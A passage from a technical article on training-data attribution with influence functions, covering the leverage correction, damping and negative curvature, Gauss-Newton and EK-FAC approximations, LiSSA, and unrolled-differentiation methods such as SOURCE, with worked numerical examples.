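Removing the example also removes its contribution to the curvature, which leaves A − xxᵀ. Because the loss is quadratic, one Newton step with this new matrix gives the true change, −e (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x. To compare the two, multiply A⁻¹x by the new matrix:

(A − xxᵀ) A⁻¹x = x − x (xᵀA⁻¹x) = (1 − h) x.

The number h = xᵀA⁻¹x is the example's leverage. Dividing by 1 − h and inverting the matrix gives (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h), and therefore

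true change = estimated change / (1 − h).

Equivalently, as Dorseuil and colleagues put it, the residual of a training example is 1 − h times the residual it would have if the model had been trained without it. Zhang and Zhang found the same substitution in wide networks, and their fraction κ/(κ + s) is a lower bound on the leverage of any training example.

The ranking stays the same when all training examples have equal leverage, as with the mean, but unequal leverage can change it. For example, suppose the model y = θx is fitted to four training examples (x, y), which are (3, 7), (1, −3) and two copies of (1, 3). The best fit is θ = 2.

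| Example removed | Leverage | Estimated change in θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| (1, −3) | 0.08 | +0.42 | +0.45 |
| (1, 3), either copy | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The influence function ranks (1, −3) as the most influential example, but removing (3, 7) moves θ more than twice as far. The example (3, 7) pulls the line so close that its residual is only 1, and this small residual makes its estimated influence low.

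Rubinstein and Hopkins turned the correction into a general method, the rescaled influence function. It replaces each example's influence estimate with a Newton step for removing that example alone, then adds these steps to estimate the effect of removing a group. In logistic regression, dividing by 1 − h does this with little extra computation. On a cat-versus-dog classification task with 9,600 images and 2,048 features, ordinary influence estimates ranked groups of images incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added mislabeled images, such as a car labeled as a truck, to a training set and estimated how removing each one would change the model's prediction for that image. The ordinary estimates were too small and the rescaled ones were much closer, which matters when searching a dataset for deliberately planted errors.

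Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, prove that the factor 1 − h, which the influence function omits, appears in a broad class of regularized convex models when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. They then simulated logistic regression with twice as many features as examples. With weak regularization, the average leverage was about 0.69, so the influence function typically captured less than a third of the true effect. But it still put 94 percent of pairs of examples in the right order, which gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.88. The corrected estimates raised tau to 0.99 or more. With strong regularization, the average leverage was below 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

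*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) describes how the effects of removing individual training examples are distributed when a model has about as many parameters as examples. In a model with few parameters and many examples, an example's influence depends only on the example itself, but in this setting it also depends on all the other training examples. Cui's formula uses the Hessian computed without the removed example. In simulations with 4,000 features, most examples had small or moderate effects and a few had much larger ones. On average, the effect was greatest for examples near the boundary between the two classes.

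Stronger weight decay lowers every example's leverage, which should bring the influence estimates closer to the true effects. The results on Iris and MNIST fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, some networks had higher correlations without weight decay, though those differences may be due to chance.

Leverage alone is also unlikely to explain the very low correlations in large networks. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, estimates that were too small by a factor of three still gave a nearly correct ranking, whereas the Spearman correlation for ResNet-50 on MNIST was 0.22. Leverage probably varies more among real images than among simulated examples, which would distort the ranking more. But Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their correction only on logistic regression. In a deep network, removing an example can also change the curvature in several directions, and the curvature changes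 again as the parameters move, so dividing by 1 − h would no longer give the exact effect.

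## Negative and near-zero curvature, and the choice of damping

Dividing by 1 − h accounts for the curvature that disappears with a removed example, but it still requires inverting the curvature matrix, which is hard to do reliably in a trained deep network. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero and some are negative, so researchers add damping before inverting it, and the scores can depend heavily on how much they add.

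The problem is easiest to see one direction at a time. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvectors form a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the curvature of the training loss along the j-th of them. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the components of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient in that direction. With damping λ, the estimated leave-one-out effect is

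(1/n) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / (μⱼ + λ).

Suppose there are only two directions, a steep one with eigenvalue 10 and gradient product aⱼbⱼ = 1, and a nearly flat one with eigenvalue 0.001 and gradient product 0.01. Leaving out the factor 1/n, the steep direction contributes 1/10 = 0.1 and the flat one 0.01/0.001 = 10. The undamped score is 10.1, and almost all of it comes from the flat direction, which has the smaller gradient product. Damping of 0.01 lowers the score to about 1.0, and damping of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.2, while the steep direction's contribution stays near 0.1.

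Small errors in the eigenvalue of the flat direction also matter. If it is estimated from a sample of the training data as 0.002 instead of 0.001, the undamped score falls from 10.1 to 5.1. An error of 0.001 in the eigenvalue of 10 has no visible effect.

Rescaling the scores would be harmless, but damping can also reorder them. A second training example with gradient products 3 and 0.001 scores 1.3 without damping, far below the first example's 10.1. At λ = 0.1 it scores 0.31 and the first example only 0.20. The order switches at a λ of about 0.044, and the formula gives no way to tell which order is right.

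A real network has millions of flat directions, which together can outweigh the steep ones. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) approximates the Hessian by averaging the outer product of each training gradient with itself. The mean squared component of the training gradients along an eigenvector of this matrix equals the corresponding eigenvalue, μⱼ. If the query's gradient follows the same pattern, a typical product aⱼbⱼ has a magnitude of about μⱼ, and its term in the sum has a magnitude of about μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ). Without damping, this is 1 for every direction, so the many flat directions outweigh the few steep ones. With damping, it stays near 1 where μⱼ is much larger than λ and drops toward zero where μⱼ is much smaller, so the choice of λ roughly determines how many directions contribute substantially to the sum.

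If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all directions get the same weight, 1/λ, and examples are ranked by the dot products between gradients. The simplest of the three curvature choices that Sindlinger and colleagues evaluate is a version of this limit with the gradients scaled to equal length. They say it may be a better choice than it sounds.

### When an eigenvalue is negative

Now let the flat eigenvalue be −0.001 and keep everything else the same.

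| Damping λ | Score with eigenvalue 0.001 | Score with eigenvalue −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | −9.9 |
| 0.0009 | 5.4 | −99.9 |
| 0.001 | 5.1 | undefined |
| 0.0011 | 4.9 | 100.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Shifting one eigenvalue by 0.002 has turned a helpful example into a harmful one. A little damping makes the estimate worse. At λ = 0.001, the damping exactly cancels the eigenvalue and the formula divides by zero, while values of λ just below and just above this give scores of about −100 and +100. The two columns agree only once λ is much larger than the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue.

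The reversed sign correctly describes how the stationary point moves when the loss is altered, but this is not helpful to know, because the trained parameters sit on a ridge of the loss along any direction of negative curvature. The implicit function theorem requires an invertible Hessian but not a positive definite one, and Schioppa and colleagues use this to prove that the formula holds without convexity. If the original loss has a stationary point with an invertible Hessian, the altered loss has one nearby, and the formula gives its position to first order.

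Along a direction of negative curvature, however, that stationary point is a maximum. Suppose the training loss is −½cθ² along one direction, with c > 0 and the parameters at θ = 0, and the removed example's loss has slope g there. Reducing the example's weight by ε moves the maximum to −εg/c. Gradient descent from θ = 0 moves in the opposite direction, toward positive θ if g is positive, and continues away from the maximum. Schioppa and colleagues point out that retraining is not guaranteed to end at the stationary point the formula describes.

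They also show that negative eigenvalues can be large in magnitude. Their ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had a most negative eigenvalue of about −5, while the regularization in the experiment was on the order of 10⁻⁴. Adding 10⁻⁴ to −5 barely changes it, and a λ just above 5 would let that direction dominate every score. A λ of 10 would be safe, but it would give a weight of 0.1 to a completely flat direction and 0.05 to one with eigenvalue 10, so much of the curvature information would be lost.

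When the Hessian has eigenvalues of exactly zero, the formula has no unique answer, as happens when the mean is written as a sum of two parameters. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) therefore estimates the whole set of new solutions, and its method reduces to the influence function when the Hessian is invertible. However, the set does not determine which solution training would reach.

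### How solvers treat these directions

Solvers handle flat and negative directions differently. Conjugate gradient works by minimizing a quadratic, which has no minimum when some of the curvature is negative. It also divides by the curvature along each direction to set the step length, so steps in nearly flat directions are huge. Schioppa and colleagues tested whether influence scores predict how losses change when a network trains further on a slightly altered loss. With conjugate gradient, the correlations always fluctuated around zero.

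Schioppa and colleagues switched to the conjugate residual method, which looks for the vector t that brings Ht as close as possible to v. That distance has a minimum whatever the signs of H's eigenvalues. They recommend the method for deep networks because otherwise a numerical failure could be mistaken for a failure of influence functions. The method fixes only the solver, so an exact solution still has reversed signs along directions of negative curvature and enormous weights on flat directions.

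This failure can't account for the low correlations that Basu and colleagues or Karthikeyan and Søgaard found, because they used LiSSA or an exact inverse instead.

Another option is to use only the directions in which curvature is large. Schioppa and colleagues find these with the Arnoldi iteration, which approximates the leading eigenvectors from Hessian-vector products, and hold the parameters fixed in every other direction. In their experiments on correcting mispredictions, they ran 64 iterations and kept 32 directions. Finding these directions took up to two hours, and scoring the training data then took a few minutes. In the two-direction example, keeping only the steep direction gives a score of 0.1 however small the other eigenvalue is. The score is therefore stable, but flat directions contribute nothing to it. The method selects eigenvalues by absolute size, so it would keep a large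 negative one such as −5 without changing its sign.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse with the remaining directions. It compresses the gradients by random projection, keeps the r directions in which the training gradients are largest, and treats the others as flat, with weight 1/λ. At λ = 0.01, this gives 1.1 in the two-direction example, close to the full calculation's 1.0. When r is zero, the method reduces to a dot product of gradients. In tests on a small version of the language model GPT-2, the estimates agreed with retraining nearly as well as those from the full matrix, at values of r far below the number of projected dimensions. This suggests that a damped estimate needs accurate curvature in the steep directions but only a rough guess elsewhere.

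### The hidden damping in LiSSA

LiSSA adds damping of its own whenever it stops early. With a step size α, chosen small enough for the steepest directions to converge, the first J terms of its series give a direction with eigenvalue μ the weight

α[1 + (1 − αμ) + … + (1 − αμ)^(J−1)] = [1 − (1 − αμ)^J] / μ.

As J grows, the weight tends to 1/μ if μ is positive. But in a very flat direction, every term in the bracket is close to 1, so the weight is at most about αJ. Damping of 1/(αJ) would give the same upper bound. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) derives this equivalence and concludes that a run with nominal damping λ behaves as if its damping were λ + 1/(αJ).

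With α = 0.01 and 5,000 iterations, a common choice, the hidden damping is 0.02. For the eigenvalue of 0.001, the truncated series gives a weight of 49 instead of 1,000, and the supposedly undamped score is about 0.6 instead of 10.1. Lowering the hidden damping to 0.001 would take 100,000 iterations. Two studies that report the same λ may therefore have used quite different amounts of damping if their step sizes or iteration counts differed.

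An advantage of stopping early is that the truncated weight stays positive when μ is slightly negative, because adding up J terms imitates J steps of gradient descent, which moves away from the crest in the direction a network would actually take. For the eigenvalue of −0.001, the score is again about 0.6. Large negative eigenvalues still ruin the calculation. With μ = −5, each term is 5 percent larger than the last, so over 1,000 terms they grow by a factor of more than 10²¹.

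*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* speeds up the series' convergence by rescaling the problem with EK-FAC, so that flat and steep directions converge at more similar rates. The speedup depends on how well EK-FAC describes the curvature and requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Most recent work avoids negative eigenvalues by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Consider a network with one parameter θ and one output f(θ), and let ℓ be the loss as a function of that output. Differentiating ℓ(f(θ)) twice gives

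ℓ″ · (f′)² + ℓ′ · f″.

The first term can't be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The second term can have either sign. It multiplies the slope of the loss, which measures how wrong the output still is, by the curvature of the network. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first term, which amounts to treating the network's output as a linear function of its parameters.

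For example, let f(θ) = θ², with a target of 1 and loss ½(f − 1)². At θ = 0.5 the Gauss-Newton term is 1 and the second term is −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5. At θ = 1 the network fits the target, so the second term vanishes and the true curvature equals the Gauss-Newton term, which is 4.

With many parameters and outputs, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ DᵢᵀBᵢDᵢ,

where Dᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For any direction v,

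vᵀGv = (1/n) Σᵢ (Dᵢv)ᵀBᵢ(Dᵢv) ≥ 0,

because convexity makes every term in the sum at least zero. So G has no negative eigenvalues, and G + λI is invertible for any positive λ.

G still has many zero eigenvalues. Its rank is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For MNIST that is 600,000, so a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters has more than 24 million directions in which G is exactly zero, ignoring any penalty on the parameters. These directions do less damage than their number suggests, because no training example's gradient has a component along them, so they contribute nothing to the sum.

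Small but nonzero eigenvalues cause the harm, and confident predictions help create them. For two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This derivative falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. So although the Gauss-Newton Hessian solves the problem of negative curvature, the choice of λ matters as much as before.

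How much it discards depends on the network. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which the discarded term is small. The term vanishes when the network fits every training example almost perfectly, and it shrinks in very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in the parameters. In networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, it vanishes within each layer but can persist between layers. Early in training, none of these conditions has to hold, and the term may carry information about how the network would respond.

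### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Dropping the second term leaves the matrix the same size. One layer of the small GPT-2 model has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has 2.4 million weights, and its curvature matrix has more than five trillion entries.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores all curvature between layers. Within a layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the activation entering the weight times the gradient at the output it feeds, so each entry of the curvature matrix is an average over the data of activation terms multiplied by gradient terms. (The labels for these gradients come from the network's own predictions, so for cross-entropy the average equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian.) K-FAC replaces this average of products with the product of two averages, one over the activations and one over the gradients. For the GPT-2 layer, it needs a 768 × 768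 matrix and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, about 10 million entries in total. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the approximation for the whole layer.

K-FAC replaces the average product with the product of the averages, which is exact only if activations and gradients vary independently. For a single weight and two examples, if the squared activations are 4 and 0 and the squared gradients are 0 and 4, the average product is 0. If the squared gradients are 4 and 0 instead, the average product is 8. K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4 in both cases.

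EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one as the mean squared component of the gradients in that direction. In the one-weight example, this recovers the correct values of 0 and 8. With more weights, the eigenvectors may still point in the wrong directions, which EK-FAC can't correct. EK-FAC also makes damping easy, because one only adds λ to each stored eigenvalue, so trying ten values of λ takes little more work than trying one.

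### How researchers choose λ

Most researchers take λ from earlier papers. Wang, Deng and colleagues collected the defaults for several methods: 10⁻² for influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, 10⁻³ with LiSSA, 10⁻⁵ with an explicit inverse, and no damping for TRAK, which works on randomly projected gradients. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) follows previous work in using 10⁻⁸ with K-FAC, only to keep the inversion numerically stable.

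These values are hard to compare because adding λ to the Hessian of the summed loss has the same effect as adding λ/n to the Hessian of the average loss. With n = 50,000 examples, a damping of 500 for the summed loss is equivalent to 0.01 for the average loss. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* notes this kind of discrepancy between its own damping values and those in an earlier paper on the same type of model.

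Wang, Deng and colleagues also measured how much the choice of damping matters. They varied the settings of six attribution methods on an MNIST classifier, a ResNet-9 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, and GPT-2. They scored the results by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over models retrained on random subsets of the data, using 50 retrained models per experiment. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS. The best settings for one dataset and network were often poor for another.

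Part of the threefold increase may be due to the solver. By default, conjugate gradient ran for ten iterations with no convergence check, and damping makes the equations easier to solve as well as changing their solution. Either way, a researcher who started with a damping of 10⁻⁴ would have reported much lower accuracy.

The same experiments showed why projecting gradients onto more dimensions could lower TRAK's score in earlier tests, even though it preserves more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that λ was too small. More dimensions bring in more near-zero eigenvalues, and with a suitable λ the larger projections performed better.

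Tuning λ against retraining defeats the purpose of a method meant to avoid retraining, so Wang, Deng and colleagues looked for a rule that needs only the trained model. They prove, under assumptions that they admit do not always hold strictly, that for most queries raising λ from zero at first improves the expected agreement with retraining. To decide where to stop, they calculate

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = Σⱼ μⱼaⱼ² / (μⱼ + λ)ᵏ.

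Here aⱼ is again the query's gradient component, but the gradient is of a function of the predicted probability instead of the loss. The ratio ξ compares the mean of the weights 1/(μⱼ + λ) with their root mean square, with each direction counted in proportion to its share of t₁. It equals 1 when all the weights are the same and approaches 0 when a few flat directions have weights far above the rest. The rule is to pick the λ at which ξ, averaged over a set of queries, is closest to 0.5.

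In the two-direction example, for a query whose squared gradient components equal the eigenvalues, ξ is 0.02 without damping, 0.35 at λ = 0.01 and 0.995 at λ = 0.1. The rule would give a λ of about 0.014.

Wang, Deng and colleagues tried the rule in six settings, from logistic regression to a transformer trained on piano music. It always did much better than no damping and was often close to the best possible λ. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well as 0.5. A simpler rule, setting λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed percentile, failed because no single percentile worked in every setting.

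The threshold of 0.5 has no derivation, and the tests covered only one measure of agreement. The rule is still a clear improvement on copying a number from another paper, because it adapts to the network's eigenvalues. It also removes a bias from comparisons between methods. If researchers choose λ to maximize agreement with retraining and then report that agreement on the same queries, the reported agreement will be too high. This bias matters more because λ also penalizes movement of the parameters, which changes the quantity being estimated.

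### Does better curvature improve agreement with retraining?

A more faithful Hessian does not necessarily give more accurate scores, because the formula's other assumptions fail in deep networks. Hong and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, so that they could compute every version of the curvature matrix. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each, which averages out much of the variation between runs.

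Hong and colleagues compared the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The LDS generally fell in that order, with the first two close together at the top. They also measured each approximation's error by applying the exact Hessian to its estimate of H⁻¹v and checking how close the result was to v. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table splits the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into steps. The first figure in each cell is the step's share of the added error, and the second is its share of the lost LDS.

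| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Block matrices to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The −2 percent is a slight gain.)

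An approximation's share of the error often differs widely from its share of the lost agreement. After ten epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian added 4 percent of the error but accounted for 72 percent of the lost agreement. The term that the Gauss-Newton Hessian drops, including its negative curvature, is evidently informative in a barely trained network. After 1,000 epochs, the switch made little difference, and ignoring the curvature between layers did the most harm.

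Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the lost agreement to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. Their figures support this for the error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for no more than 46 percent of the lost agreement in any network they tested. EK-FAC is worth using instead of K-FAC, but much of the agreement is still lost, particularly from treating layers separately.

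Instead of damping, Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with an eigenvalue smaller than 10⁻⁴ in absolute value, and they did not test other cut-offs. The choice of curvature matrix should matter less as the damping λ grows. The gaps between methods also narrowed as the networks approached convergence.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compared EK-FAC, K-FAC and TracIn, which uses no curvature, on a larger model, GPT-2. EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining best. This result and the gain that Li and colleagues found over plain dot products make it likely that better curvature approximations help beyond toy networks, at least for predicting the effect of changing many examples at once.

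Poor curvature estimates did not necessarily cause the low correlations in single-removal tests. In Hong and colleagues' networks, agreement fell with depth for every method, including the exact Hessian. This lends some support to the decline with depth that Basu and colleagues saw on Iris, where agreement was also sometimes poor even with an exact inverse.

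## Unfinished training and the choice of checkpoint

Even with an exact inverse Hessian, an influence estimate can be inaccurate if training stopped before the gradient of the training loss reached zero, as it usually does in deep networks. Further training would then move the parameters whether or not an example is removed.

With the data 0, 0, 0, 4 again, full training would end at θ = 1. Suppose it stops early at θ = 0.6, where the gradient of the average loss is −0.4. If we then remove the 4 and retrain from this warm start until convergence, θ moves from 0.6 to 0, a change of −0.6. Deleting the 4 contributes −1 to this change. Further training contributes +0.4, because it would have moved θ from 0.6 to 1 even if we had kept all four numbers.

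| Number removed | Change in the optimum | Warm-start change from 0.6 | Influence estimate at θ = 1 | Influence estimate at θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| One of the zeros | +0.33 | +0.73 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| None | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping early adds 0.4 to every measured change and subtracts 0.1 from every estimate. Uniform shifts like these don't affect correlations, which is how Koh and Liang could defend their test on an unconverged network. But they distort the sizes of the effects. Warm-start retraining makes a zero look more influential than the 4, and the measured effect of removing a zero is almost five times the estimate.

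More generally, let g be the gradient of the training loss at the stopped parameters. Take ε off the weight of example z and make one Newton step from there, using the Hessian of the full training loss. The parameters change by

−H⁻¹g + ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

The first term is the rest of training, which is the same for every example, and the second is the influence estimate. With ε = 1/n, only the second term shrinks as the dataset grows, so on a large dataset even a small leftover gradient can outweigh the effect of the deletion. Bae and colleagues (2022) measure this contribution separately, as a non-convergence gap.

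Anyone who has scored the whole training set can check for this problem by adding up the estimates. The sum is ∇L(q, θ)ᵀH⁻¹g, which is zero if training has converged. In the table, the estimated parameter changes for the 4 and the three zeros add up to 0 at θ = 1 and to −0.4 at θ = 0.6. With damping, the sum is still zero at convergence.

A control run can remove the shift from the measurements. Training for longer on all four numbers moves θ by +0.4, and subtracting this from −0.6 gives the correct −1. But this correction is exact only if retraining converges and has no randomness. If each run covers only half its remaining distance, the subtraction gives −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, half the true effect. If the order of the training batches also varies, each run makes different progress, and subtracting one control run does not remove that variation.

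### The ImageNet experiment

Basu and colleagues encountered this problem on ImageNet when they trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set with a recipe designed for speed. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 92.302 percent of the test images. They drew two queries at random: a kit fox with a loss of 2.634, at the 83rd percentile of test losses, and a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, with a loss of 0.081, at the 37th.

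For each query they scored the whole training set, then removed the 50 images with the highest influence one at a time, continuing from the trained parameters for two epochs, about 5 percent of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15 for both queries. With 50 removals the standard error is about 0.14, so the results are compatible with no relation. Some of the selected images looked relevant, such as a red wolf and a dingo for the fox, but the fox's list also contained an iguana and an African elephant.

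They then ran a control, training the original network for two more epochs without removing any images. Accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, to 92.336 percent, but one query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. The large drop must be the fox's, because the lizard's loss was too small to fall that far. If the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the network's probability for the fox's correct label about doubled, from 7 to 14 percent.

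Every measured effect for the fox therefore includes a change from further training that could easily be much larger than the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. The measurements can't show how much a deletion matters, or even whether it helps or hurts. However, a shift of exactly 0.679 in all 50 runs would not affect the correlations, which weaken only if the shift varies between runs. If the shift had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true deletion effects had one of 0.01, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the measurements.

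Basu and colleagues saw high variability among their retraining results, and they conjecture that incomplete convergence was partly responsible. A single control run can't show how much of the variability came from incomplete convergence. Repeating the control with different batch orders would have measured the variation directly. The experiment is weak evidence against influence functions because accurate and inaccurate estimates could both have produced these correlations.

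They also tried to check convergence by measuring the size of the gradient. Its norm averaged 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50, and they took this as a sign that their network was about as well trained. But they averaged the norms over batches of 128 images, and gradients from different batches can be large even when they cancel out over the whole dataset. The size of the gradient also doesn't determine how far the parameters are from a minimum. With a gradient of 0.4, the distance is 0.4 if the curvature is 1, but 40 if the curvature is 0.01.

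### What a finite training run can change

Instead of training an unfinished network for longer, one can ask where the same number of steps would have ended without the example. Suppose θ started at 0.2 and training covered half the distance to 1, stopping at 0.6. Without the 4, the same steps would have covered half the distance from 0.2 to 0, ending at 0.1, so the effect of removing the 4 is −0.5. The influence function at θ = 0.6 estimates −0.85 because it describes training that reaches the optimum.

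*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that approximates unrolled differentiation. Exact unrolled differentiation goes back through every training step, so it needs every intermediate state of the network.

The main idea is visible with one parameter. Gradient descent with learning rate η, and with ε taken off the weight of example z, makes the update

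θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η[J′(θₖ) − ε L′(z, θₖ)].

Let sₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to ε at ε = 0, let b be the gradient of the loss on z, and let μ be the curvature of the training loss. Differentiating the update gives

sₖ₊₁ = (1 − ημ) sₖ + ηb.

Each step adds a push of ηb and shrinks the effect of all earlier pushes by the factor 1 − ημ. The starting point doesn't depend on ε, so s₀ = 0. If b and μ stay constant, K steps give

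s_K = ηb[1 + (1 − ημ) + … + (1 − ημ)^(K−1)] = b[1 − (1 − ημ)^K]/μ.

This is the weight that LiSSA gives a direction when its series stops early, with the learning rate in place of the step size and training steps in place of solver iterations. For small steps, (1 − ημ)^K is close to exp(−ηKμ), so SOURCE gives a direction of curvature μ the weight

[1 − exp(−ηKμ)]/μ.

As with LiSSA, stopping early acts like damping, here with λ = 1/(ηK), because K steps of size η can carry the parameters only so far in a flat direction. For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this λ is 0.1:

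| Curvature μ | SOURCE weight | Weight with λ = 0.1 | Undamped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |

For positive curvature, the SOURCE weight is at most 30 percent above the damped weight. So the derivation gives a reason for damping besides numerical stability, and it sets λ from the learning rate and the length of training. In the earlier example with one steep and one flat direction, this run gives a score of 0.2, and a run ten times as long gives 1.05. Both scores are correct, because removing the example has a larger effect after longer training.

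For the four numbers, training covers half the distance, so the SOURCE weight is 0.5. The gradient of the loss on the 4 goes from −3.8 at the start to −3.4 at the end and averages about −3.6. The estimate is −3.6 × 0.5 × ¼ = −0.45, close to the true −0.5.

### Dividing training into segments

In a neural network, curvature and gradients change during training, so SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats their averages as constant within each one. With two segments, the estimated parameter change along one direction is

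(1/n)[exp(−η₂K₂μ₂) w₁b₁ + w₂b₂],

where the subscripts refer to the segments and w is the SOURCE weight. The exponential is the share of the first segment's effect that survives the second. If ηK is 10 in the second segment, almost nothing survives in a direction with curvature 10, while 99 percent survives where the curvature is 0.001. Later training erases the effect of an early example in steep directions and preserves it in flat ones.

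In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function at the final checkpoint. The derivation ignores correlations between gradients and curvature at different steps. The method estimates an average over batch orders, so the analyst doesn't need to know when an example came up in training.

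One test of SOURCE used two networks trained for only three epochs, one predicting the strength of concrete and the other classifying small images of clothing from FashionMNIST. In both training sets, 30 percent of the target values or labels had been replaced with random ones. Influence functions had a lower LDS than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE had the highest LDS, and its scores from one training run typically did better than the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

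These networks differed from the earlier ones in label noise as well as training length, so linear models gave a cleaner comparison. Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression on the concrete data and a logistic regression on diabetes data, again for three epochs. SOURCE with a single segment beat influence functions for every subset size they tried, and the gap narrowed as training continued. Influence functions did well when the exact optimum was used for both the estimates and the retraining results. Multiple optima and negative curvature can't explain the gap in such models, so unfinished training is the likely cause.

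However, the influence functions had a damping of only 10⁻⁸, which is practically none. With one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK), so a well-chosen damping might have closed much of the gap on the linear models. Using several segments typically improved the results on neural networks, which suggests that tracking changes during training helps in a way that a fixed damping can't.

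The advantage of segments is clearest when training has separate stages. In one experiment, a network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, a ResNet-50 learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches, then from paintings. The task was to estimate how first-stage images had affected the network's behavior on second-stage queries. An influence function cannot represent the order of the stages, so Bae and colleagues gave it the combined data, as if the final network were optimal for both stages. SOURCE kept the stages apart and again predicted the results of retraining best. Language models also go through several stages of training, so an influence function computed on a finished model could misjudge the effect of early training data in the same way.

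### Scores at different checkpoints

An analyst with only an influence function still has to choose a checkpoint, and the last one isn't always best. Wang and colleagues found that the training epoch was among the settings with the largest effect on the LDS for most attribution methods. Five epochs worked best for a small MNIST network but gave poor results for a ResNet-9 on two CIFAR-10 classes. In some cases the LDS fell as training went on, which they call counterintuitive but don't explain.

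Memorization may be one reason a later checkpoint can give worse influence estimates even when it better satisfies the zero-gradient assumption. Memorization pushes an image's estimated influence toward zero, and confident predictions also flatten the curvature. Wang and colleagues' results can't show whether this explanation is correct. They measured accuracy at each checkpoint but didn't measure whether two checkpoints ranked the same examples highly.

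Some disagreement between checkpoints reflects real changes in an example's effect. Suppose removing an example would lower the query's loss through a direction with curvature 10 and a gradient product of −1, and raise it through a direction with curvature 0.001 and a product of 0.01. Without the factor 1/n, the SOURCE weights give a score of −0.09 when ηK is 1 and +0.85 when ηK is 100. The example is harmful early on and helpful later because the harm appears within a few steps, while the benefit builds up slowly.

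In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) observed such reversals in a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helped with "sparrow", since both are animals, but later hurt when the network had to separate them. They confirmed the pattern by training without one item and comparing losses throughout the run, and also found it with damped influence functions. Removing items for short periods changed the losses most when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence.

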